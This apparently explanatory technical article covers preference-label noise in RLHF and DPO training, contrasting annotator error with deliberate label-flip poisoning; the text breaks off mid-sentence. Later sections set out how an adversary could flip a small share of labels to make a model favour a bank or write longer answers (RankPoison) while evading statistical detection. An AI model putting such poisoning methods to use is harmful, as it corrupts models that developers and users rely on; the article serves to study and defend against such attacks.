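# Telling annotator noise from adversarial corruption in preference labels

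## Preference labels and how they go wrong

Preference labels are judgements about which of two language model responses is better. Developers collect them because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have a single correct answer to copy. Before developers used such comparisons to train chatbots, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) had a person compare short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the agent learned what to aim for from those choices.

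Some preference labels are wrong. A rater may misread a response or click at random near the end of a shift. Many raters may share a habit, such as favouring the longer answer regardless of its content. Someone may also be corrupting labels on purpose. These faults need different fixes, but a developer often has to tell them apart using only the labels.

### From a comparison to a trained model

A comparison records a prompt, two responses and a label giving the preferred response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with many models. A user asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The user preferred the second answer.

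To learn from thousands of such records, developers need a rule that connects labels to quality. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 to rate players and which Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952, according to the history in Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Each response y to a prompt x has an unobserved reward r(x, y), and the chance that response a beats response b is

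P(a beats b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

The margin m is the difference between the two rewards. At a margin of 0, each response has a 50% chance of winning. The better response wins 73% of the time at a margin of 1 and 95% at a margin of 3. Adding the same constant to every reward changes none of these chances, so only differences in reward are identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would reveal them. The model also ranks all responses in a single order, so it cannot represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

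A reward model is a language model whose final layer returns a single number instead of text. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, adjusting its parameters to maximize the average of log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)). In a second stage, they train the language model that generates responses to produce ones with high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage.

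*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removed the separate reward model. The method, DPO for short, rests on a piece of algebra. For a given reward r and a penalty of strength β, the best possible policy π (the model's distribution over responses) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), where π_ref is the reference model. Solving for the reward gives β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a comparison share the prompt, so that term cancels when one subtracts their rewards. What remains is the logit z, the margin implied by the language model itself:

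z = β [ log(π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)) − log(π(b | x)/π_ref(b | x)) ].

When response a is labelled the winner, the DPO loss on the comparison is −log σ(z). A mistaken label swaps a and b, which changes the sign of z. If a model favours the better response with z = 3, its loss is 0.05 on a correct label and 3.05 on a reversed one. Label smoothing and the noise-corrected loss, two remedies for random error, both modify this formula.

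As Liu and colleagues point out, the Bradley–Terry formula treats every rater as drawing from the same preference mechanism. It doesn't account for careless, biased or hostile raters.

### One function for every kind of error

Call a label a flip when it reports the opposite of what a reference preference would have reported. Choosing the reference is harder than it sounds once raters differ in their values. Suppose for the moment that everyone shares one reward r, and that the reference always favours the response with the higher reward. Every kind of error then comes down to one function:

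ρ(x, a, b, j) = the probability that rater j's label on prompt x and responses a and b is a flip.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines error in nearly this way, as a probability that varies with the text. Letting the probability also depend on the rater accounts for some people being more careful than others. Four restrictions on ρ cover the cases that matter here.

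With *random flips*, ρ is constant, and each label is flipped independently with the same probability ε. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, call the result ε-mislabeled data. Random flips are the easiest error to simulate. *PLC-DPO* (2026) swaps the winner and loser of each training pair independently, with a probability between 0 and 30%.

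With *temperature noise*, the flip probability is ρ = σ(−|m|/T), where m is the margin between the two responses. Mistakes are common when the responses are nearly equal and rare when one is much better, and the temperature T sets how quickly mistakes become rarer as the margin grows. At T = 1, the flip probability is 27% for a margin of 1 and 5% for a margin of 3. At T = 2, it is 38% and 18%. Liu and colleagues describe models in which T can differ between raters, each of whom has a "rationality" parameter equal to 1/T. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from simulated teachers, combines the two kinds of noise by giving its teachers a rationality parameter and then separately flipping their answers with probability ε. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) uses a loosely related kind of noise in its experiments, which score each pair with a trained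 reward model and flip close pairs more often, at rates rescaled to average 20% or 40%.

With *systematic bias*, ρ depends on a feature of the responses that should not decide the label. A simple form is ρ = σ(−(|m| + c·d)), where d is the better response's length minus the worse response's length and c is how strongly raters favor length. For a margin of 1, the flip probability falls to 5% if the better response is longer and c·d = 2. If the better response is shorter by the same amount, the probability rises to 73% and most labels on that pair are wrong, which cannot happen with temperature noise or with random flips at a rate below one half.

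With *chosen flips*, ρ equals 1 on the comparisons an adversary picks and 0 everywhere else. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) defines an attacker who may reverse the labels of any set of at most K comparisons. The attacker can consider the entire dataset when choosing, so whether one label is flipped may depend on all the other comparisons and on the result the attacker wants from training.

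Flip rates are not comparable between papers that define flips differently. Here the reference label always favours the response with the higher reward, so a dataset that follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly already contains many flips, because the model is temperature noise with T = 1. Many experiments instead start from existing labels and count only the flips the experimenter adds. The 0% setting in *PLC-DPO*, for example, still contains whatever errors the dataset had to begin with.

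The four kinds differ in what the flips depend on, in whether they are independent, and in whether anyone intended them.

| Kind of error | What the flips depend on | Independent of one another? | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | Nothing | Yes | No |
| Temperature noise | The size of the margin, sometimes the rater | Yes, once the margins are known | No |
| Systematic bias | A feature such as length | Only once the feature is known; raters who share the bias err together | No |
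| Chosen flips | Anything the adversary can see | Usually not, since one plan and one budget cover them all | Yes |

The only statistical distinction here is whether errors are dependent or independent. It affects the distribution of the data, so the right kind of data could in principle reveal it. Intent is a fact about a person and is not part of ρ. A saboteur who chooses labels by rolling dice produces flips that are random in every statistical sense. A tired crew whose members all start clicking the left-hand response after lunch produces flips that occur together, without meaning any harm. In anonymous comparisons, which are stored without rater identities, some of these kinds of error produce exactly the same data.

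### When a disagreement is not an error

Treating all annotators as sharing one reward is a convenient simplification. People want different things from a chatbot, so a label that contradicts the majority may accurately reflect that annotator's preference.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined why raters disagreed in two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters split over two answers to whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one 356 words long and the other 53. In another case, they split over whether a model should refuse or list acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. After reading samples of such cases, the researchers attributed over 75% of the disagreements to factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt. Mistakes and degenerate text in the responses played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases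 and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and even there raters may have noticed the same fault and weighed it differently. However, the researchers inferred raters' motives from the text of the responses, so they would mistake a careless click on a pair with one long and one short answer for a disagreement about length.

Suppose that 70% of raters honestly prefer the long answer about necklaces and 30% honestly prefer the short one. If the majority view is the reference, the pair has a flip rate of 30%, even though nobody has made a mistake. For matters of taste, a better reference is the answer the same rater would give after reading both responses carefully and following the instructions. By that standard, the 30% are reporting correctly, while a rater who reports a preference they do not hold is producing flips, even if both have the same effect on the trained model. For the question about the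 president of South Africa, the reference can be the same for everyone.

A Bradley–Terry model fit to the pooled labels cannot distinguish real disagreement from labeling errors. It turns the 70–30 split into a margin of 0.85, the same margin it would assign if everyone preferred the long answer and 30% had clicked the wrong button. Liu and colleagues stress that researchers have to decide before estimation whether the model should serve the average rater, a subgroup or each person separately.

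Sometimes raters have no preference to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) borrow the term "non-attitudes" from survey research for answers that people give out of politeness or obligation while holding no opinion. Such a label cannot be a flip, because there is no preference to reverse. It is closest to temperature noise at a margin of zero, which is a coin toss. They distinguish non-attitudes from preferences that people assemble on the spot, artifacts of the questionnaire, and genuine preferences. Repeated questioning will not expose some of the artifacts. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each will answer consistently but they will disagree with each other, though they may share the same values. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from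 two datasets, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

### How often raters agree

The most direct way to measure careless error is to ask the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged comparisons again after three days and picked the same side in 68.0% of 75 cases. If each answer were flipped independently with the same probability ε, two answers would match with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², and 68% agreement would put ε at 20%. But a single rate fits the data poorly, because agreement was 73.9% where the participant had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The same formula gives flip rates of about 15% and 29%, and this rise in flips when the preference is weaker is the pattern of temperature noise. The sample is so small that the overall agreement rate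 could easily be ten points off in either direction.

Different people agree about as often, or less. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports that three experts labeled each of 5,651 comparisons of research reports. Pairs of experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the comparisons. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.428 overall, 0.503 for law and regulation, and 0.348 for the arts. Agreement was lower still on emotional conversations. *AttuneBench* (2026) reports mean agreement of 57.6% across its three pairs of raters, one of which agreed no more often than chance.

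In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts judged every comparison. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found diverging preferences on 39% of its comparisons, against 24% for HelpSteer2, after setting aside cases where everyone chose a tie or only a slight preference. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of MultiPref items, including those where one of them called a tie. Jha also found that on the 2,885 items where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other, the experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

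The 9.2% may reflect a difference in taste between experts and crowdworkers, but four raters with identical tastes and independent random flips would produce the same figure at a flip rate of about 18%, ignoring ties. Another of Jha's results is some evidence against simple temperature noise. The expert and crowd majorities differed about as often when the two models that wrote the responses were close in overall quality (48.1%) as when they were far apart (51.4%). This evidence is limited because a weak model sometimes writes the better response, which makes the gap between two models a poor proxy for the margin of a particular comparison.

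### Estimates of noise in public datasets

Most datasets do not include repeated judgements, so researchers have to use a model to estimate their noise rates. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, an open-source tool, on five well-known datasets. Cleanlab flags a label when a classifier that was not trained on that example confidently predicts a different one. It flagged 1.4% of samples in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in HH-RLHF (a collection of human comparisons from the AI company Anthropic) and 47.8% in Stanford Human Preferences.

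A flag means that a label and a classifier disagree, and either may be wrong. For HH-RLHF, there is reason to suspect the classifier. Pan and colleagues work with single responses and absolute labels, good or bad, and their 321,600 HH-RLHF samples are nearly twice the number of comparisons in the dataset. They seem to have counted the winner and the loser of each comparison separately. A good response that lost to an even better one would then be labeled "bad", and a classifier that sees it alone could correctly disagree. So the 39% does not estimate how many comparisons are flipped. The figure for Stanford Human Preferences is even more suspect, since a classifier that had learned nothing would disagree with about half of a balanced set of labels.

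Im and Li cite a different figure for HH-RLHF, more than 25%, from earlier work. The gap between 25% and 39% gives some idea of how much the figure depends on the method.

None of these estimates explains why a label was flagged. It might be a slip, a sincere minority view or sabotage. Shared bias can even lead the classifier to flag good labels and accept biased ones. If most raters reward length, the classifier learns to do the same, and it then flags the label of a careful rater who preferred the better short answer. The classifier also tends not to flag labels on very close pairs, because it has no confident prediction to compare them with, so the estimates miss a good deal of temperature noise.

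### What public datasets record

How much further anyone can go in separating noise from corruption depends on whether the dataset includes an identifier for each rater and whether several people judged the same pair. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) tabulates both for HH-RLHF, PRISM and its own dataset, Community Alignment. The figures for MultiPref come from *ResponseRank* (2025), which counts 227 raters in MultiPref's pool, and those for HelpSteer2 come from Jha and from *Diverging Preferences*.

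| Dataset | Comparisons | Rater identities | Raters on the same item |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 | No | 1 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | Yes | 1 |
| HelpSteer2 | About 12,000 | Not in the original release | 3 to 5 |
| MultiPref | 10,461 | Yes | 4 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | Yes | At least 10, on 2,582 prompts |

Only MultiPref and Community Alignment have both, and in Community Alignment the heavy overlap covers a limited set of prompts. HH-RLHF has neither. Even where several people judged each pair, the publisher may have merged their answers before release. HelpSteer2 first appeared as averaged scores without its most contested examples, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues later released the individual labels with the help of the dataset's creators. Jha had to drop two of four candidate datasets, one because no two people had rated the same item and the other because it lacked individual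 labels. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) could use only a small part of one source dataset because most of its comparisons had a single labeler.

Details about who the raters are, such as age or country, are even scarcer. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes that public preference data rarely include information as fine-grained as PRISM's. Privacy is part of the reason. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), a study of rater disagreement on subjective tasks, treats collecting rater identifiers as a risk in itself when the subject is sensitive. Its method instead uses demographic details and answers to a survey about online preferences.

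## Why anonymous comparisons cannot separate error from sabotage

HH-RLHF has 169,352 comparisons, each with one label and no record of who gave it. In a dataset like this, careless raters and saboteurs can produce exactly the same distribution of labels. When they do, a developer who suspects tampering cannot tell which group was responsible, no matter how many such labels there are.

### What unlimited data would reveal

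A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the observable data determines it. To show that a quantity is not identifiable, it is enough to describe two possible worlds where the quantity differs but each dataset is equally likely in both. For example, the level of a reward is not identifiable, unlike the differences between rewards, but this is harmless.

Having too little data is a different problem. Three labels on answers about Icelandic tax law reveal very little about what raters want from such answers, but more labels would help. When two worlds produce the same distribution of labels, more labels make our estimate of that distribution more precise but can't show which world we are in. In intermediate cases, the data narrow a quantity to a range but don't determine its exact value.

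For sabotage, then, the question is whether a world with saboteurs can match a world without them.

### Saboteurs who invert their preferences

Suh, Tan and Zhao (2016), in *Adversarial Top-K Ranking*, modelled a crowd with two kinds of rater. A share η of the raters label honestly, following the Bradley–Terry model. The others do the reverse: where an honest rater would pick response a with probability p, a saboteur picks it with probability 1 − p. A label from a randomly chosen member of the crowd therefore favours a with probability

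ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p).

Now take a crowd with no saboteurs, in which careless slips cause random flips at rate ε, on top of the ordinary randomness of Bradley–Terry. A label favours a with probability

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

The two expressions are identical when ε = 1 − η. Suppose that honest, careful raters prefer a in 80% of comparisons. If 10% of raters are saboteurs, the observed win rate is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If there are no saboteurs but every rater accidentally reverses their choice 10% of the time, the win rate is also 0.74.

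The two worlds match for every value of p, so no other pair of responses can distinguish them. A pair that honest raters would split 60–40 comes out at 0.58 in both worlds, and one they would split 95–5 comes out at 0.86. Comparing easy pairs with hard ones, or fitting a reward to all of them at once, therefore gives the same result in either world.

A third possible explanation, also mentioned by Suh and colleagues, is adversaries who answer at random. If 20% of the crowd does this, whether out of malice or boredom, the win rate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, which is 0.74 again. A mixture of slips and sabotage can also produce this rate. With a share s of saboteurs and a slip rate e for everyone, the total rate of reversals is s + e − 2se, so 5% saboteurs and a slip rate of about 5.6% also give 10%. With the Bradley–Terry assumption, a developer may be able to estimate the total, but not how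 it divides between slips and sabotage.

The formula assumes that each label comes from a newly drawn rater. Real raters label hundreds of comparisons each, so a single saboteur corrupts a whole batch. But if the platform assigns comparisons at random and the publisher shuffles the records, the corrupted labels are scattered evenly through the file, just as accidental errors would be. With saboteurs, the total number of reversals would vary more from one dataset to the next, but the developer has only one dataset and so cannot observe that variation.

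Being unable to separate error from sabotage matters little for recovering the reward in this case. Anyone who knows η can recover the honest rate for each pair by computing (observed rate − (1 − η)) / (2η − 1). In the example, that gives (0.74 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.8, whether the 10% came from saboteurs or from slips. Suh and colleagues build their ranking algorithm on this correction. The number of comparisons needed to find the best items in a collection grows as 1/(2η − 1)², which is about 1.6 times the all-honest number when η is 0.9 and 25 times when η is 0.6. At η = 0.5, every label is a coin toss and the honest rate cannot be recovered.

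The cause matters more for what the developer does next. The developer can reduce slips with clearer instructions or shorter shifts, but has to remove a saboteur, who may otherwise try something more damaging in the next round of collection.

The correction also assumes that most raters are honest. Suh and colleagues restrict η to values above one half because a crowd that is 10% honest and has reward r produces the same labels as a crowd that is 90% honest and has reward −r. Recent methods for language models have the same symmetry. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each comparison a weight w between 0 (the label is reversed) and 1 (the label is sound), and estimates the weights together with the model. Reversing every label and replacing every w with 1 − w leaves the likelihood unchanged. The algorithm reaches the solution in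 which most labels are right because it starts from an ordinary DPO fit, which treats the labels as correct. That assumption is sensible, but the comparisons alone give no reason to prefer it to the alternative.

### Many explanations for one win rate

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a result that does not use the Bradley–Terry formula. This matters because an inverting rater is a rather special saboteur, and the match might be an accident of that formula.

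In their model each rater has a stable type, which can stand for values, a reading of the instructions or any other lasting trait. Faced with a comparison, a rater may prefer the first response, prefer the second, or have no strict preference, which covers ties, refusals and indecision. Score these answers +1, −1 and 0. If the interface insists on a choice, a rater with no preference tosses a fair coin. For each comparison, three quantities describe the population:

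- The average preference μ is the mean score over all raters.
- Persistent disagreement τ is the variance, from one rater to another, of each rater's own mean score. It is zero if all raters behave alike, however erratic each of them is.
- The non-binary mass α is the probability that a rater has no strict preference.

A forced, anonymous label favours the first response with probability (1 + μ)/2. Unlimited labels therefore reveal μ. About the other two quantities they reveal only that

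α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

If a rater has no preference a fraction a of the time, their mean score is at most 1 − a from zero. Averaging this over raters gives the first bound. The square of a number between −1 and 1 is never larger than its absolute value, so averaging the squared scores gives the second.

Saravanan and colleagues also show that the bounds can't be tightened. For any permitted μ and α, a population of identical raters has τ = 0, and a population that combines raters who always choose the first response, raters who always choose the second and raters who never have a preference reaches the upper limit on τ. Mixing these two populations gives every value of τ in between, so every point in the region corresponds to a possible population.

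The clearest case is a comparison on which labels split evenly, so that μ = 0. Perhaps every rater wavers from one day to the next (τ = 0, α = 0). Perhaps half the raters firmly prefer one response and half firmly prefer the other (τ = 1, α = 0). Or perhaps nobody has a preference and the interface forced them all to pick at random (τ = 0, α = 1). The labels look like fair coin tosses in all three cases. In the first, the developer might reasonably average the noise away; in the second, it would be better to give different users different answers; and in the third, the question was a bad one.

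In the earlier example, the win rate of 0.74 means μ = 0.48, so α can be anything up to 0.52 and, if α is zero, τ can be anything up to 0.77. Three of the crowds described above have values of α and τ in that region.

| Crowd, with an honest win rate of 0.8 | μ | τ | α | Observed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater slips 10% of the time | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 10% of raters invert their preferences | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.74 |
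| 20% of raters have no preference and toss a coin | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

The inverting saboteurs show up as persistent disagreement, which is also how an honest minority with the opposite taste would show up.

If two worlds give the same distribution of labels, no test based on the labels can tell them apart. A test that uses the labels to choose between the worlds will give each answer equally often in both, so its error rates in the two worlds add up to exactly 1, and at least one of them is 50% or more. For example, a test for sabotage that raises a false alarm in only 5% of innocent datasets will also raise the alarm in only 5% of the sabotaged datasets that match them, and will miss the other 95%. Saravanan and colleagues prove this for any number of labels and for any finite set of comparisons analysed together. For the same reason, if the two worlds require different actions,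 no rule based on the labels can reliably choose the right one in both.

They also simulated three kinds of disagreement that had the same win rates but called for different responses. With 512 anonymous labels per comparison, a rule that used only those labels stayed close to chance. Because they built the simulated data from the constructions in the proof, the simulation checks the mathematics but gives no evidence about real raters.

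Their model contains no adversary, so applying it to sabotage is an inference. The limit on tests still holds, because its proof needs only two worlds with equal distributions, however those worlds arose. The region of possible explanations also applies to saboteurs who act as a stable type of rater, as the inverting ones do. It does not cover an adversary who reads the whole dataset and then flips up to K labels where that does the most harm, since raters in the model answer independently of one another. Such an adversary could leave a pattern that a crowd without saboteurs would be unlikely to produce. The argument shows that some saboteurs cannot be detected from anonymous labels, but it does not rule out detecting clumsy ones.

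### A saboteur with a consistent goal

Imitating random errors limits what a saboteur can achieve, because flipping labels equally often on all pairs weakens the signal without shifting it in any particular direction. An adversary with a goal can do better by labelling as an honest annotator with a different reward would.

An adversary who wants a chatbot to recommend a certain bank could label comparisons by sampling from the Bradley–Terry model with a reward r′, which equals the true reward r plus 2 for any response that recommends the bank. Suppose one response beats another by a margin of 1 under r, but only the worse response recommends the bank. Honest raters would choose the better response 73% of the time. Under r′ its margin is −1, so the adversary would choose it only 27% of the time.

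These labels fit Bradley–Terry perfectly because the adversary used Bradley–Terry to make them. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) give the exact condition for a perfect fit. The data fit if and only if each response to a prompt can be given a positive score such that, for every pair of responses, the odds that the first is labeled the winner equal its score divided by the second's. The adversary's labels meet this condition, with e raised to the power r′ as the score. Pukdee and colleagues also prove that when the condition holds and the model is flexible enough, training recovers the preferences in the data exactly, so here the model learns r′, including the bonus.

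An earlier paper, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023), makes the same point in terms of the rater. If a rater follows Bradley–Terry, the best-fitting reward is the logarithm of that rater's own preference distribution, up to a constant. In a simulation with 32,768 comparisons, the learned reward closely traced the two-peaked distribution assigned to an artificial rater. Neither theorem models an adversary, but both hold regardless of the rater's motives. A crowd of honest customers who love the bank would produce the same labels and the same trained model.

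The adversary needs to change labels only on comparisons in which exactly one response recommends the bank. When both responses recommend it, or neither does, the bonus cancels and r′ has the same margin as r, so honest labels are already consistent with r′. Suppose that HH-RLHF contained 500 comparisons in which only one response recommended the bank, and that the other response was better by a margin of 1 in each. Flipping about 230 labels, or 0.14% of the dataset, would lower the better response's win rate from 73% to 27%, and the resulting labels would still fit Bradley–Terry exactly.

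An adversary who also supplies the responses has an even easier task. Pukdee and colleagues show how to build a dataset that teaches any desired reward. The designer draws the losing responses from any suitable distribution and independently draws the winning ones from the same distribution reweighted by the exponential of the desired reward. The model then learns the reward from the difference between the two. They offer this as a way to design good training data, but the same method can also teach a harmful reward.

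Suppose the adversary can't choose which comparisons to label and only makes up a share s of the crowd. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that a mixture of Bradley–Terry raters with different rewards cannot, in general, be represented by a single Bradley–Terry model. Adding labels drawn from r′ to labels drawn from r therefore tends to leave a misfit, but this misfit is an unreliable way to detect the adversary for two reasons.

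First, a careful saboteur can avoid the misfit. If honest raters favour a response with probability p, a saboteur who supplies a share s of the labels can push the pooled rate anywhere between (1 − s)p and (1 − s)p + s. With 10% of the labels, that means between 0.72 and 0.82 on a pair with p = 0.8, and between 0.45 and 0.55 on an evenly matched pair. The saboteur can choose any alternative reward whose win rates stay inside these ranges, then label each pair so that the pooled labels fit that reward exactly. This takes good knowledge of how the honest raters would answer, and it allows only modest changes, but they are enough to decide which of two evenly matched responses the model learns to prefer.

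Second, a single reward can also fit honest raters' labels poorly. Dumoulin and colleagues describe two people who rate coffee, one of whom likes it iced and the other hot. A model that fits a single reward to their pooled, anonymous labels learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither enjoys. In this toy problem, Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two tastes without rater identities by fitting a model that allowed for two raters, but the same approach failed in a larger experiment with sentences. So a poor fit can reveal that more than one preference went into the data, but it can't show that one of them was dishonest, and a perfect fit doesn't show that the labels were sound.

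### Dropping the assumptions

The arguments so far assume that labels are anonymous, that each pair has only one label, that the developer has no trusted labels, and that nothing is known in advance about what the true reward could be. The first two assumptions hold for HH-RLHF, and whether the last two hold depends on the developer.

The inverted-rater argument depends on anonymity. Suppose the same rater answers two comparisons, each with an honest win rate of 0.8. If every rater slips independently 10% of the time, the better response wins both comparisons with probability 0.74 × 0.74, or 54.8%. If 10% of raters are saboteurs, it wins both with probability 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.04, or 58.0%. The win rate on each comparison is 0.74 in both cases, but the probability of winning both differs because honest raters tend to be right on both comparisons and saboteurs tend to be wrong on both.

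Suh and colleagues estimate an unknown η from patterns of this kind across sets of two and three comparisons. These patterns carry information about η only if one knows which labels came from the same rater. The team did not test the method because, even for a moderate number of items, it needed more storage than their computers could handle. Their guarantee for it also requires more data, with the amount growing as 1/(2η − 1)⁴.

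Linking even two labels from the same user helps with honest disagreement. Shirali and colleagues show that anonymous labels are not enough to determine the average reward across a population with mixed tastes. A win rate of 0.74 could mean that everyone has a mild preference, with a margin of about 1.05, or that 74% of people have a margin of 10 and the other 26% have a margin of −10, for an average of 4.8. With paired labels from each user, Shirali and colleagues can correct DPO's objective part of the way towards the average.

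When each label is linked to the rater who gave it, slips can be distinguished from consistent inversion. Sabotage still can't be distinguished from sincere dissent, because a rater who always inverts the majority's preference gives the same answers as one who really holds the opposite view. An attacker can also open a thousand accounts and give one answer from each, which makes the labels effectively anonymous again.

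Collecting several labels per pair from different anonymous raters does not break the inverted-rater match, because ten labels on the same pair behave like ten independent draws at a rate of 0.74 in both cases. Asking the same rater twice, by contrast, does separate slips from lasting disagreement. Extra labels from different raters do make it easier to find individual labels that look out of place, which is very hard with a single label per pair, even under ideal conditions. Luo and colleagues assume that the true margin is known and that a label is equally likely to be intact or reversed. The best possible guess is then wrong 27% of the time at a margin of 1 and 5% of the time at a margin of 3. To find every reversed label in a dataset of n comparisons, the margins have to be somewhat larger than the natural logarithm of n. For a dataset the size of HH-RLHF, that logarithm is about 12,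 a margin at which an honest rater would choose the worse response about six times in a million.

Collecting more labels for each pair shows which response most raters prefer and which labels disagree with the majority. With five labels per pair, an adversary would need three to reverse the majority, rather than just flipping a single label. But a label that disagrees with the majority may come from a careful rater, especially when the two responses are similar in quality.

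Trusted labels undermine the argument from a consistent alternative reward. On comparisons about the bank, the trusted source prefers the better answer 73% of the time, compared with 27% in the dataset. A majority vote over 21 such trusted labels would be correct with a probability of about 99%. Trusted labels also settle the mirror-image problem, because they show whether most of the crowd is honest or inverted. But they can expose a false reward only on the kinds of comparison they cover, so 21 trusted labels about cooking would not help detect one about the bank. They also cannot identify the cause, because honest raters who share a bias towards the bank would differ from the trusted source by just as much as paid saboteurs.

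Finally, a developer may rule out some rewards in advance. If the name of a bank should never affect the quality of an answer, then r′ is not an acceptable explanation of the data, and a fitted reward that depends on the name suggests a problem with the labels. But the developer has to think of the bank, or at least of features like it, beforehand.

More general restrictions can help locate the reversed labels. Luo and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a fixed number of known features, and that typical margins grow faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under these and some milder conditions, their method recovers the right weights, up to an overall scale, and finds the reversed labels whose margins are large enough, even when a constant fraction of the dataset is reversed. The guarantee covers some deliberate attacks, because the choice of which comparisons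 to reverse may depend on the features in any way. But it holds only if the initial fit points in the right direction, so it does not cover an adversary who controls enough labels to reverse that fit.

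## Systematic rater bias compared with deliberate poisoning

Sabotage and honest rater bias can both make labels favour a particular brand, opinion or style, whereas random flips don't favour any kind of answer. A developer who looks for such a preference to detect sabotage may therefore find honest bias instead. Length is the most useful example because it is easy to measure, and because researchers have both measured how much sincere raters favour long answers and built an attack that makes a model write them.

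### How much honest raters favour length

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) analysed 30,847 judgements from MultiPref. When one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, raters chose the longer one 73% of the time. The size of the gap made little difference, as the figure was 71% for all pairs with a ratio of at least 1.25 and 74% for those with a ratio of at least 3. Models trained on such labels learn to write longer answers. After DPO training on these labels, a small model's average answer grew from 289 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 385.

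Some of the preference for longer answers is sound judgement, since a longer answer is often more complete. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, asked practising lawyers to compare AI-written legal documents of different intended quality. The better documents were nearly always longer, so the researchers tried to separate length from quality by regenerating the weaker document in each pair to make it the longer one. When 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of these altered pairs, their preference for the better document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps a document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for about two thirds of the original preference above chance. The regenerated documents may also have contained more useful analysis, in which case this estimate overstates the bias.

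Other data show less length bias. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes a "consistent but modest" bias, with chosen responses only slightly longer than rejected ones. So there is no standard level of honest length bias above which a developer could treat labels as suspicious.

### An attack that makes models write more

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack called RankPoison. The hypothetical attacker wants a chatbot to write longer answers, which cost more because companies charge by the token, without making the model noticeably less safe. The attacker can read the whole dataset but can change only the labels.

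RankPoison starts with the comparisons in which the shorter response was preferred. It keeps those that a reward model trained on clean labels scores as nearly tied, because flipping them does little damage to whatever else a model learns from the data. It then flips the labels where the difference in length is greatest, up to 5% of the dataset. Wang and colleagues tested this on PKU-SafeRLHF, using labels for which of two responses is less harmful, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the poisoned data.

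| Training labels | Answers longer than the clean model's | Average answer (tokens) | Test pairs where the reward model prefers the longer response | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 63.1 | 41.5% | 7.4% |
| 5% flipped, "random" | 57.1% | 73.5 | 46.1% | 13.7% |
| 5% flipped, RankPoison | 73.1% | 85.6 | 50.2% | 9.9% |

Wang and colleagues drew their "random" flips only from comparisons that the shorter response had won, so every flip favoured length. Truly random flips would have gone in both directions. If the original labels are treated as correct, these flips amount to a simple systematic length bias, with a fixed probability of error when the shorter response should win and no errors otherwise. The table therefore comes close to comparing unintentional rater bias with deliberately chosen flips, at the same number of flips. The chosen flips lengthened more answers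 and did less harm to safety.

The reward model's preferences are a bigger problem for anyone looking for sabotage. Honest labels in this dataset favour short answers, presumably because a brief refusal is often safer than a detailed reply. The attack moved the reward model to 50.2%, almost no overall preference for length. A developer testing for length bias would therefore have found less of it after the attack than before, and might well have flagged MultiPref, whose raters were sincere.

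### What in the labels could separate the two

The overall lean towards length can't do it. Ferrara and colleagues model rater k's choice between responses a and b with

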